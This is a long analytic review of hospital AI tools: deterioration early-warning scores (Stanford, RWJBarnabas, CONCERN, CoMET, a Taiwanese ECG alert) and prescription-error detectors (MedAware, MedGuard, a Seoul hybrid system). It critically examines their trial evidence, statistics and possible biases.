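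Fewer escalations are also hard to interpret. Perhaps the huddle led to earlier treatment and patients stayed well enough to remain on the ward. Or perhaps the nurse, with the doctor already at the bedside, no longer needed to call the rapid response team to get a doctor's attention. That would save the team's time without improving the patient's condition. A fall in transfers to intensive care is more reassuring, but a transfer is also a decision, made by people who had just discussed the patient because of the alert.

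### RWJBarnabas: straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas, by contrast, alerts the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse. A committee there concluded that this would reduce administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The system had been too sensitive, so the hospitals adjusted it and settled on green for scores up to 30, yellow up to 59 and red from 60. A red score triggers a text message to the team's phones with the main reason for the alert.

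The software holds back the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). The rapid response team usually consists of a nurse and either a doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner. They examine the patient, judge on the spot whether she needs intensive care, and give their assessment to the staff looking after her.

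Thomas Nahass and colleagues published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) gives these figures for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Andy Anderson, a co-author and the group's chief medical officer, said in Southwick (2026), *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that patients were reaching intensive care sooner. Both can be true, since the same number of patients can arrive earlier. The figures do not prove that earlier visits prevent unnecessary transfers, although Pennic says they do.

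After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Odds are deaths divided by survivors, so the death rate fell by less than 18%. Applying the reduction in odds to the earlier death rate of 23.1% gives about 19.8%, a fall of roughly 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 before adjustment.

The hospitals were already improving before most of them had the alerts. In June 2024, Anderson said that mortality across the group had fallen by 20% in two years (Cheney, 2024, *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%*). The index had been running across the group only since March 2024, after a pilot at one hospital from May 2023 and tests at three more. The pandemic was also receding, and the hospitals had introduced a sepsis alert with a standard set of orders, begun reviewing deaths for lessons, and worked on staffing and beds in intensive care. Adjusting for how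 ill patients were does not remove the effect of these other improvements in care. A comparison with patients whose scores never reached 60 would help, like the one Kaiser made with its lower-risk patients, but RWJBarnabas Health's announcement does not mention one.

The mix of patients who reached 60 may also have changed. Suppose that 1,000 patients crossed the threshold before the launch and 231 of them died. After the launch, nurses measure vital signs more often because of their training, and the software detects brief abnormalities it used to miss. Another 242 patients now cross the threshold, all of whom would have survived anyway. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 18.6% (231 of 1,242), although no lives have been saved. A milder version of this may have happened. The raw figures imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but risk adjustment reduced this to 18%, which suggests that the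 later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with. The adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the patients' records.

The outcome was death in hospital, whereas Kaiser counted all deaths within 30 days. If a visit from the team leads a dying patient to choose hospice care at home, the hospital's death rate falls even though the patient doesn't live any longer.

Along with introducing the alert, the hospitals trained staff, and Anderson told Southwick that the project showed a need to standardise the rapid response teams and have a full one available day and night. As at Kaiser, such a team can help patients whatever their score. The researchers credit the combination of training, greater awareness and alerts, and the senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

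The figures for activations support the same conclusion. Per 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more included a visit from the team and about 3 fewer ended in death after adjustment. If the extra visits explained the whole difference, the team would have saved about 27% of the additional patients it saw. Only 23% of high-risk patients had been dying before, so this would require the additional patients to have been sicker than average and the team to have rescued most of those who were going to die. It is more likely that some of the fall in deaths came from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, and some from the training and the general improvement in care. The programme may well have saved lives, but how much the index contributed is unknown, and the small 2013 trial of a similar alert in St. Louis gives no reason to assume its contribution was large.

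### What each route leaves to the bedside nurse

Stanford counted fewer rapid response calls as a success, while the RWJBarnabas programme was meant to work through more of them. A hospital cannot judge either approach by the number of calls without also knowing what happened to the patients.

Suppose the pneumonia patient's score climbs from 58 to 66 at 3 a.m. At Stanford, her nurse then has a reason to talk to the doctor, even if the nurse isn't confident in her own judgment. They both know the patient, and they decide whether the score reflects something harmless and whether to call the rapid response team. But the alert adds work for two people who are already busy, and the huddle may not happen if the doctor is dealing with an emergency elsewhere.

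At RWJBarnabas, the alert goes to a team whose job is to respond, so the nurse does not have to persuade anyone, and the team deals with the false alarms. But the ward staff lose some control over the first step, because the team can arrive before anyone has asked for the nurse's opinion. Even so, more than 60% of high-risk stays had no activation after the launch. The software had held back the alerts for some of these stays, and in other cases the team presumably judged a full response unnecessary.

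The group's written guideline tells doctors that AI tools add to their judgement and do not replace it. Anderson says the doctor and nurse make the final decision. Neither statement specifies which doctor decides if the response team wants to move the patient to intensive care and her own doctor does not.

Neither route helps a patient whose score stays low. In the Yale data, a threshold of 65 would have caught only 30% of deteriorating patients and a threshold of 54 about half, so RWJBarnabas's threshold of 60 would have caught between those shares. The other patients still depend on a nurse who notices something is wrong and calls for help, perhaps while the screen shows green or yellow.

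## Three randomised trials of risk displays and warnings

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is a risk score based on nurses' worry about their patients. Its developers, led by a team at Columbia University, trained it on records of how often nurses check a patient, at what hours, and whether they add comments.

Suppose the pneumonia patient's ward requires vital signs every six hours. Her nurse thinks she looks paler than she did this morning and starts checking every two hours. Each set of readings may be unremarkable, but the extra checks show that the nurse is worried. Rossetti's *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024), the supplement to the published trial, gives another example, in which a nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually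 near 90.

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a value in red. Electronic records have no good equivalent, and colleagues rarely read the comments nurses type into them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

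CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour to alert a doctor to a nurse's suspicion, which the doctor may not know about. The first Epic Sepsis Model also used clinicians' behaviour as an input, but this was a mistake because it could alert a doctor to her own suspicion. CONCERN's method depends on nurses having time to act on their worry. If a nurse has too many patients to make extra checks, the software cannot detect her worry.

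CONCERN gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and updates it every hour. The icon is passive, and staff can click on it to see the reasons for its colour and the recent trend. In the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) planned for 2% to 3% of patients to be red and between 10% and 25% to be yellow. They expected the yellow patients to benefit most, because staff would usually know about the red ones already.

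The protocol also cites a preliminary study on old records, in which CONCERN detected deterioration 42 hours earlier than MEWS, the older bedside score, with similar accuracy. However, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents the early warning as a result of the trial.

### CONCERN on 74 hospital units

The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues reported it in a 2024 preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025. The researchers used cluster randomisation, assigning whole hospital units by chance instead of individual patients. A computer chose 37 units to have the icon and 37 to continue with usual care.

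If the computer had assigned individual patients, the same nurse might have looked after one patient with an icon and another without. What the nurse learned from the first patient could have changed how they cared for the second. Researchers call this contamination, and it usually makes an effective tool look less effective than it is. Randomising by unit reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it, because a doctor with patients on several units can apply habits learned on one unit to patients on another.

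The trial included 60,893 admissions. The table shows the outcomes Rossetti and colleagues reported, with hazard ratios adjusted for age, other illnesses, time in intensive care and several other factors. Each hazard ratio compares the rate of an event with and without the icon, among patients who have not yet had the event. A value below 1 means the rate was lower with the icon.

| Outcome | Icon (33,024) | Usual care (27,869) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
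|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Discharged alive | 30,754 | 25,521 | 1.107 (1.089–1.126) |

The death rate was 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch calculated as one death avoided for every 250 patients. Patients on units with the icon also had less sepsis but 24.9% more unplanned transfers to intensive care.

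Patients in the icon group also went home sooner, though probably by less than the 11.2% given in the preprint, which appears to be an error. The average stay was 157.9 hours with the icon and 172.7 hours without it, a reduction of 8.6%, which matches the adjusted ratio of 0.914. The published paper seems to repeat the 11.2% figure, because Liu's *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, a physician's summary of that paper, also pairs 11.2% with a ratio of 0.91.

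### Deaths that the CONCERN trial did not count

The five outcomes in the table add up to exactly 33,024 and 27,869, so each admission counts only once, under whichever outcome happened first. If the pneumonia patient developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday, she would count as a sepsis case, not as one of the 446 deaths.

The count of deaths leaves out patients who moved to intensive care and died there, which matters because there were more transfers with the icon. Dividing the counts by the hazard ratios gives a rough estimate of 281 deaths without the icon instead of 181, and 404 transfers instead of 505, a difference of about 100 in each. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that earlier transfer gave staff the chance to save patients, and it may well have done. But some of the additional patients transferred probably died, although it is unlikely that all of them did. The preprint's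 main results do not include total deaths, which would show how much the uncounted deaths matter.

Another group of deaths is missing because the researchers excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate, do-not-intubate or comfort care order before any of the events in the table. Excluding patients who arrived with such an order is reasonable, but doctors also write these orders later in a stay, when the icon could influence their decisions. If a red icon prompts a doctor to ask a dying patient about resuscitation, and she declines it and dies the next day, her death isn't counted. The death of an identical patient on a unit without the icon would be. The Toronto study of CHARTwatch had a similar problem with palliative care.

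The 2021 protocol by Rossetti and colleagues excluded only hospice and palliative care patients. It listed 86 units, not 74, and did not include sepsis among the outcomes. According to the supplement, however, eligibility and outcomes stayed as originally proposed.

Rossetti does explain the other changes. The researchers originally planned to compare each unit's results over time, using data from before the launch, and to update the model every three months. So many patients moved between units that they analysed individual admissions instead. They also checked the model's performance at the first health system, decided it did not need updating, and used one version throughout. These are sensible reasons, and a trial of a single version is easier to interpret.

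Patients' moves between units still complicate the results. For most outcomes, the researchers divided each stay into 12-hour shifts and attributed an event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that shift. Suppose the pneumonia patient spends three days on a unit with the icon, moves to one without it, and dies the next night. Her death is counted under usual care, even if the decisions that affected her outcome were made on the first unit. Moves in the other direction would tend to offset this, unless the icon affected where patients went.

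### How certain is the CONCERN result?

A cluster-randomised trial is less precise than a trial that randomises the same number of patients individually. Patients on the same unit share staff and tend to have similar illnesses, so their outcomes are correlated. Chance can also put more of the high-risk units in one group. In this trial, 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group.

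Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of patients in a cluster, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect. With about 823 admissions per unit, even a very small correlation makes a difference. These rough calculations use the counts and hazard ratios from the trial:

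| ρ | Design effect | Interval for death | Interval for sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.53–0.78 | 0.86–0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 0.50–0.83 | 0.84–1.02 |
| 0.005 | 5.1 | 0.42–0.99 | 0.79–1.09 |

The intervals in the top row, calculated as if every patient were independent, match those in the preprint. Yet Rossetti and colleagues write that all their analyses accounted for clustering. Either outcomes barely differed between units after the other adjustments, or the method did not account for clustering adequately. The result for deaths could still hold if outcomes within a unit were modestly correlated, but the sepsis result is weak evidence because it would not hold with even a slight correlation.

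The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the protocol, the researchers planned for enough patients to detect a fall in deaths of about a quarter, and the trial found a fall of more than a third, which is a lot for an icon that required no action. They attribute this to CONCERN warning the whole team several shifts before a crisis and making nurses' concerns visible to doctors who were waiting for abnormal vital signs. Staff on the units with the icon also received training, posters and pocket cards, which may have encouraged doctors to take nurses' worries more seriously, whatever the colour of the icon.

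CONCERN probably did change care, since the rise in transfers is hard to explain otherwise, but its effect on all deaths may be considerably smaller than 36%. A second randomised trial would be the best way to find out. NIH's *Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (CONCERN)* (2024) instead describes an observational follow-up study at five sites. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* says the team plans to spread the tool to Vanderbilt, Washington University and the remaining Mass General Brigham hospitals. That work can show whether other hospitals manage to use CONCERN, but it would be weaker evidence on deaths. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* reports that some hospitals outside the trial have already adopted it.

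### Virginia: sicker patients moved towards the display

The University of Virginia tested a display based mainly on patients' physiology. CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories) analyses the signal from a patient's heart monitor, including subtle changes in heartbeat and breathing, and combines it with blood tests and vital signs. Every 15 minutes it updates an estimate of how far the patient's risk has risen. The trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), cites some evidence that showing staff such a score could help. In an earlier trial of more than 3,000 very small newborns, deaths fell by about a fifth when staff could see a score based on heart rate.

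The Virginia trial covered one floor with 85 beds for cardiology and heart surgery patients. The researchers grouped the rooms into 14 clusters and randomly chose which clusters would have the display, choosing again every two months. Research coordinators discussed the scores on ward rounds. If a score rose by two or more within three hours, a guideline suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider telling a doctor or nurse practitioner, but no action was compulsory.

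*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 10,422 visits. The main outcome was the number of hours in the first 21 days before a patient died or had a cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, an emergency breathing tube or an emergency transfer to intensive care. The display made no difference to this number. Among patients who had one of these events, those with the display had more hours before it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

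Inaccurate predictions probably don't explain this. Patients whose score rose sharply stayed in hospital for 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 days for others. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the tool predicted deterioration accurately, especially when the cause was respiratory, even though its developers had built it five years before the pandemic.

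More seriously, staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display. The researchers censored these patients at the move, meaning that they stopped following them and recorded no event. In the protocol, they had allowed for a loss of 11%, partly from moves and partly from the new draw every two months. They had also assumed that the display would not influence which room a patient went to, but staff tended to move sicker patients to beds with the display.

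In an invented example of how this could hide a benefit, each group starts with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are heading for an emergency.

| | Display | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients heading for an emergency | 50 | 50 |
| Emergencies the display prevents | 10 | 0 |
| Patients moved to a display bed before the emergency | 0 | 10 |
| **Emergencies the trial counts** | **40** | **40** |

The display has prevented a fifth of the emergencies in its group, but the trial finds no difference because staff have moved some of the sickest patients out of the comparison group. A larger trial would have the same bias. Contamination may also have hidden a benefit, because staff on this floor looked after patients with and without the display, and each new random draw moved the display to different rooms.

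The moves suggest that clinicians trusted the display enough to want it for the patients who worried them most, whereas the usual complaint is that staff ignore such tools. But clinicians may have moved patients for other reasons, such as wanting a sick patient in a room that is easier to watch. They can also value a display without treating anyone differently because of it. Keim-Malpass and colleagues conclude that future trials should pay more attention to how clinicians interpret the scores and communicate about them.

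### Taiwan: a warning sent to the physician

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an active warning. Their software used a neural network to estimate a patient's risk of death from an ECG. If the risk was higher than that of 95% of an earlier reference population, the software sent the physician a report and a message warning of high risk. About 10% of the hospital patients were above this threshold, rather than 5%, because they were sicker as a group than the reference population.

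The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% of those in the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). This would be expected if the warnings were responsible, because physicians received them only for high-risk patients. Physicians also gave high-risk patients more intensive care in the alert group than in the control group.

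The Taiwanese trial's outcome is more convincing than CONCERN's because it includes every death within 90 days, even when a patient moved to intensive care and died there. But the confidence interval for the main result only just excludes no effect, and 13 of the authors may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software.

It is also unclear how the warning saved lives. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the control group. If the groups were about equal in size and a tenth of each had a high-risk ECG, that is about 2 deaths in the alert group and 19 in the control group. The difference in deaths from all causes was much larger, at about 56, so most of the benefit probably came from preventing other deaths.

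That is plausible, because the ECG seems to reveal more than heart disease. In the control group, patients with high-risk ECGs were also more likely to die of sepsis and cancer. A warning may therefore have prompted physicians to look again at patients who were seriously ill from any cause. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established how the alert reduced deaths.

### Why the results may differ

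These trials did not test whether the choice of recipient affects how well a warning works. It may explain why the Taiwanese and Virginia results differed, since the Taiwanese warning reached a physician who could act on it, while the Virginia display was on a screen that anyone could leave to someone else. But CONCERN was also a passive display, and its trial found the largest fall in deaths. In St. Louis, software paged a particular nurse and patients did no better. Choosing the right recipient may still help, as RWJBarnabas assumed when it sent alerts to its rapid response team. Testing this would require sending the same score by two routes and comparing the results.

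The tools may also have differed in how much new information they gave clinicians. CONCERN showed doctors what nurses were worried about, and an ECG can look ordinary to a physician even when software finds signs of danger. On the Virginia floor, specialist staff were already looking after heart patients with continuous monitors, so the display may have added less. This explanation fits all three results, but it is also untested. Researchers could test it by asking clinicians to estimate a patient's risk before they see the score, then checking whether the score changes their estimate or the treatment they give.

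There is a little more evidence that intensive care matters. Its use rose in both trials that reported fewer deaths, and Liu recommends that hospitals increase their intensive care capacity before adopting CONCERN. But neither trial shows that the additional intensive care saved patients. At Kaiser Permanente, deaths and transfers to intensive care both fell, so extra transfers can't be the only way to benefit. A hospital with no free intensive care beds might benefit less from either tool, but that is also untested.

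Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured success. The Virginia trial counted an emergency transfer to intensive care as a bad outcome, even if it saved the patient's life. CONCERN's benefit would look smaller by a similar measure. Before adjustment, its deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers together came to 2.4% of admissions with the icon and 2.8% with usual care, a relative reduction of 11%, compared with 42% for deaths alone. So if the Virginia display also led to earlier transfers, the trial's main outcome could have hidden some of the benefit. The choice of measure cannot fully explain the result, because the Virginia researchers also compared deaths within 21 days and reported no improvement in patients' outcomes.

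The bias from moving patients between beds is easier to prevent. In VITAL-MD, which Kim and colleagues are running in Korea, each hospital switches to the alerts as a whole, so staff cannot get alerts for a worrying patient by moving her to another bed in the same hospital.

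## MedAware and MedGuard: finding prescriptions that do not fit the patient

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that fixed rules produce about drug orders. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The number of warnings is part of the problem. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the rules at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and that staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

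Many of these overrides are good decisions. Doctors often explained that the patient had tolerated the treatment before. Reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, and the proportion varied with the type of alert. It was at least 63% in every study for allergy warnings, but fell as low as 27% for warnings about kidney function. For drug interactions it ranged from 0% to 95%, probably because reviewers' criteria differed as well as hospitals. A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether the alerts or the doctors are at fault.

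### How software learns which orders are unusual

Outlier detection uses past prescriptions instead of written rules. The software estimates how often similar patients receive the prescribed drug or dose, and flags the order if they almost never do.

Suppose the pneumonia patient's doctor means to order gentamicin but clicks on gliclazide, a diabetes drug a few lines further down the list. Gliclazide lowers blood sugar, which can be dangerous in someone who doesn't have diabetes. The fixed rules find nothing wrong, because the dose is standard. An outlier detector would work like this, with invented numbers:

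1. It searches her record for signs of diabetes, such as a diagnosis, high blood sugar or another diabetes drug, and finds none.
2. It calculates how often the hospital's past patients without such signs received gliclazide. The answer is 16 in 160,000, or 0.01%.
3. It compares that figure with a threshold, set here at 0.1%, and flags the order because 0.01% is lower.

The alert means the order is improbable. The chance that the order is a mistake depends on why those 16 earlier patients received the drug.

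| Past patients | Number | Received gliclazide | Received it by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| With signs of diabetes | 40,000 | 6,000 (15%) | 2 |
| Without signs of diabetes | 160,000 | 16 (0.01%) | 8 |

In this example, eight of the 16 patients flagged had diabetes that nobody had recorded, so only half of the alerts would be right. The software would catch eight of the ten mistakes. It would miss the other two because those patients had diabetes and the drug looked normal for them.

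MedAware, a commercial system from Israel, builds a separate model for each drug. Each model describes the patients who usually receive the drug and the circumstances in which doctors prescribe it, according to Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020) in *Associations of physicians' prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*. The software flags drugs that don't fit the patient, unusual doses, duplicate treatments and orders that conflict with laboratory results. It doesn't need a handwritten rule for each drug, such as gliclazide, so it can catch mistakes that rule writers didn't anticipate.

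### Rare treatments and common mistakes

Because the method looks for unusual orders, it can flag treatment that is unusual but correct. MedGuard, a Taiwanese system, flags drugs that don't match any diagnosis in the patient's record. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes surgeons who prescribed colchicine for inflammation after an operation, while the software suggested gout. Psychiatrists prescribed low doses of quetiapine for insomnia or anxiety, but the software mostly associated the drug with illnesses treated with higher doses, such as schizophrenia.

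The method can also miss an error that many doctors make, such as prescribing too low a dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, cite an estimate that 32% of patients in Asia who take the newer anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat are on a dose outside the approved instructions. Doctors there may be especially worried about bleeding, but doses below the approved level are associated with more strokes and no fewer major bleeds. Software trained on those patients' records would treat too low a dose as normal, whereas a fixed rule containing the approved dose could flag it.

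### MedAware on a ward in Israel

The first tests of MedAware used old records. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya, 2017) tested it on records from Boston. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020) then reported 10,668 alerts on outpatient records from 2009 to 2013 at two academic medical centres. The hospitals' existing rules would not have produced 68.2% of them. Reviewers read the charts behind 300 alerts and judged 92% accurate, given the data in the record, and 79.7% clinically valid.

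The medical device company Becton Dickinson funded the 2020 study, according to Medical Xpress' *Machine learning system makes more alerts for med errors* (2020). MedCity News reported that MedAware had no part in the study's design or funding. However, Becton Dickinson had invested in MedAware three years earlier (HIT Consultant, *MedAware Raises $8M for AI-Powered Platform to Eliminate Prescription Errors*, 2017), so it had an interest in the result.

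Segal, Segev and colleagues (2019) ran the software live for 16 months on one medical ward at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, alongside the hospital's existing alerts, and reported the results in *Reducing drug prescription errors and adverse drug events*. The ward's own staff judged each alert. The last column of this table applies the published percentages to 10,000 drug orders. The accuracy figure comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Research shows Israel's MedAware can reduce prescription errors, save lives*.

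| | Share | Per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with an alert | 0.4% | 40 |
| Alerts raised after the drug was dispensed | 60% | 24 |
| Alerts that staff judged accurate | 89% | 36 |
| Alerts that staff judged clinically valid | 85% | 34 |
| Alerts that staff judged useful | 80% | 32 |
| Alerts followed by a changed order | 43% | 17 |

Most of the alerts concerned orders that had become unsuitable because the patient's condition had changed. If the pneumonia patient's kidneys begin to fail on the third day of gentamicin, an order that was right when the doctor signed it becomes dangerous, and a check that runs only at signing can't catch it. Catching such changes may be the most useful thing the software does. But a hospital could also rerun its fixed rules whenever a new test result arrives, so the benefit may come mostly from continued checking rather than from the statistical method.

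The staff's ratings are encouraging, though independent reviewers might have been harsher. It is also unclear how many of the 17 changed orders were due to the alerts. A doctor who saw the new kidney result might have stopped the gentamicin anyway, and there was no ward without the software for comparison.

### The errors that MedAware leaves unflagged

The Sheba trial measured how often the alerts were right, but not how many errors the software missed. To find out, someone would have had to read a large sample of the 99.6% of orders that had no alert.

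Data from Leviatan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the share of errors MedAware catches. Among 1,652,896 orders at Sheba between 2014 and 2017, it flagged 3,738, or 0.23%, as wrong when the doctor wrote them. Studies in the United States and Britain have found errors in 2% to 14% of prescriptions. Even a 2% rate would mean about 33,000 errors at Sheba, of which the software would have caught at most about 11%. Some of the errors in those studies were presumably minor, and Sheba's doctors may have made fewer. But Leviatan and colleagues, whose work MedAware partly funded, acknowledge that the software cannot flag every error.

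The system flagged 0.37% of a doctor's first five orders for a particular drug, and 0.13% once the doctor had ordered it more than 40 times. It was also more likely to flag orders written late in a long run of shifts. People tend to make mistakes in these circumstances, which suggests that the alerts detect some real errors. After adjustment, the rate of flagged orders was about 1.4 times as high on busy shifts. The study's most striking figure, that doctors were 8.2 times more likely to err on busy shifts, is misleading because it counts shifts with at least one flagged order, and a doctor who writes more orders has more chances to have one flagged.

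Sheba still uses the software. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that it produced about a hundredth as many alerts as the hospital's older rules and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". The second figure is probably a rate per alert, because doctors changed an order after 43% of MedAware's alerts, and in another study, *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts*, they accepted 5.3% of rule-based alerts, about an eighth as many. If so, 100 of the old alerts would lead to about five changes and the single MedAware alert that replaced them to an average of 0.43, so the old rules would have led to more than ten times as many changes in total. Many of those changes may have been trivial, but a hospital that switched off its rules because MedAware's alerts are better could lose some useful warnings.

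### MedGuard: a wrong drug or a missing diagnosis

MedGuard relies on a table of drugs and diagnoses that tend to occur together. Its developers built the table from 1.3 billion prescriptions for 23 million people in Taiwan's national health insurance records. If nothing in a patient's record justifies a drug, the software alerts the doctor and uses the patient's age and sex and the doctor's specialty to suggest diagnoses that would justify it.

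Liu and colleagues followed 44 doctors who used it in the outpatient clinics of a hospital in Taichung during 2023. The doctors wrote 438,558 prescriptions, and the software raised an alert on 10,006 of them (2.28%). Doctors accepted at least one suggestion in 5,658 of these cases (56.55%).

Doctors usually accept these alerts by adding a suggested diagnosis to the patient's record, so this result is less of an improvement on fixed rules than it sounds. When the software flagged amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, doctors accepted 92 of 146 suggestions, each time by adding high blood pressure as the diagnosis. The prescriptions had presumably been right and the records incomplete. Completing the records is useful because other software and other doctors rely on them, but it did not prevent any drug errors.

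Liu and colleagues don't report how many accepted alerts led to a different prescription. They cite a two-year study of an earlier version, in which doctors accepted 48.88% of alerts but changed the prescription in 28.08% of those cases, or about 14% of all alerts.

| | Alert rate | Accepted | Followed by a changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAware at Sheba | 0.4% of orders | Not reported | 43% of alerts |
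| MedGuard, earlier version | 3.12% of prescriptions | 48.88% | 14% of alerts |
| MedGuard in Taichung | 2.28% of prescriptions | 56.55% | Not reported |

The alert rates are closer than they look, because MedGuard's rate is per prescription sheet, and a sheet listed about three drugs on average. MedGuard flagged about 1% of individual drugs.

Acceptance varied by specialty, from 97% in ophthalmology to 25% in psychiatry and zero in rheumatology. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomach from steroids, so they were right to reject the software's suggestions that their patients had ulcers or acid reflux.

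The monthly acceptance rate also fell during the year, from 72% to 51%. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors learned from the alerts and stopped making the obvious omissions, which left the harder cases. But only 17 doctors used the software at first, and those who joined later may have been less keen on it. Alert fatigue would also produce this decline. The study had no control group, so it can't show which explanation is right. Some of the researchers work for MedGuard's maker.

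A doctor in a hurry might also add a diagnosis the patient doesn't have, just to clear the alert. The false diagnosis would then seem to justify the drug at every later visit, so the software would not warn about it again. The study did not check whether doctors did this.

### What acceptance can and can't measure

Studies often report how many alerts doctors accept, partly because acceptance is easy to count, but doctors can accept a bad alert or reject a good one. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts from a conventional system and judged only 28 of them clinically relevant. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382, so at least 154 of the alerts they let stand were irrelevant. The researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the figures exaggerate how poor the system was overall. They still show that a hospital can't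 judge whether its alerts are right by how often doctors accept them.

A correct alert also does not necessarily prevent an injury. Without the alert, a pharmacist might have caught the error later, or the patient might have taken the wrong dose and come to no harm. MedSafer, a program that identifies drugs an older patient could stop taking, was tested in a randomised trial. According to the Lown Institute's *How electronic tools can help deprescribe in the hospital*, doctors stopped at least one drug for 55% of patients with the program and about 30% without it. But the trial found no significant difference in adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medicines.

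### Twenty-two studies and one persistent gap

Like MedAware, some other systems miss an unknown number of errors. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for medication error detection*, found 22 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, 15 of them about prescribing. More than half of the 22 used old records, and more than half took place at a single centre. Few tested a model at a hospital other than the one that supplied its data, and only one used a large language model. The studies of outlier detectors often reported that more than 75% of alerts were right, but they did not systematically measure sensitivity.

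The other models learn from examples labelled as errors, and the labels are often poor. One team trained its model to predict which orders doctors would cancel, although only about 70% of cancelled orders were real mistakes. Another trained its model on pharmacists' interventions in Strasbourg. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on more than two million orders, but identified only 46% of the cases where a pharmacist had intervened.

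A Japanese model for correcting doses of prednisolone, a steroid, is another example of how little a good AUROC can mean in practice. Its AUROC was 0.92 and it caught 95% of the doses that needed correcting, but only 1.3% of its alerts were right, so a pharmacist would have to check about 77 alerts to find one error.

### Rules and a learned model together in Seoul

Fixed rules can catch errors that an outlier detector would miss because they are common, while a learned model can catch combinations of circumstances that no rule covers. Jeong and colleagues combined the two in a system for anticoagulant prescriptions, developed at Seoul National University Hospital. It has 44 rules about patient factors such as weight and kidney function, and 1,129 about drug interactions. The learned model, which uses gradient-boosted trees trained on 75,200 prescriptions, estimates the chance that a pharmacist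 would need to intervene. The system assigns a risk of 100% to any order that breaks a rule and uses the model's estimate for the rest.

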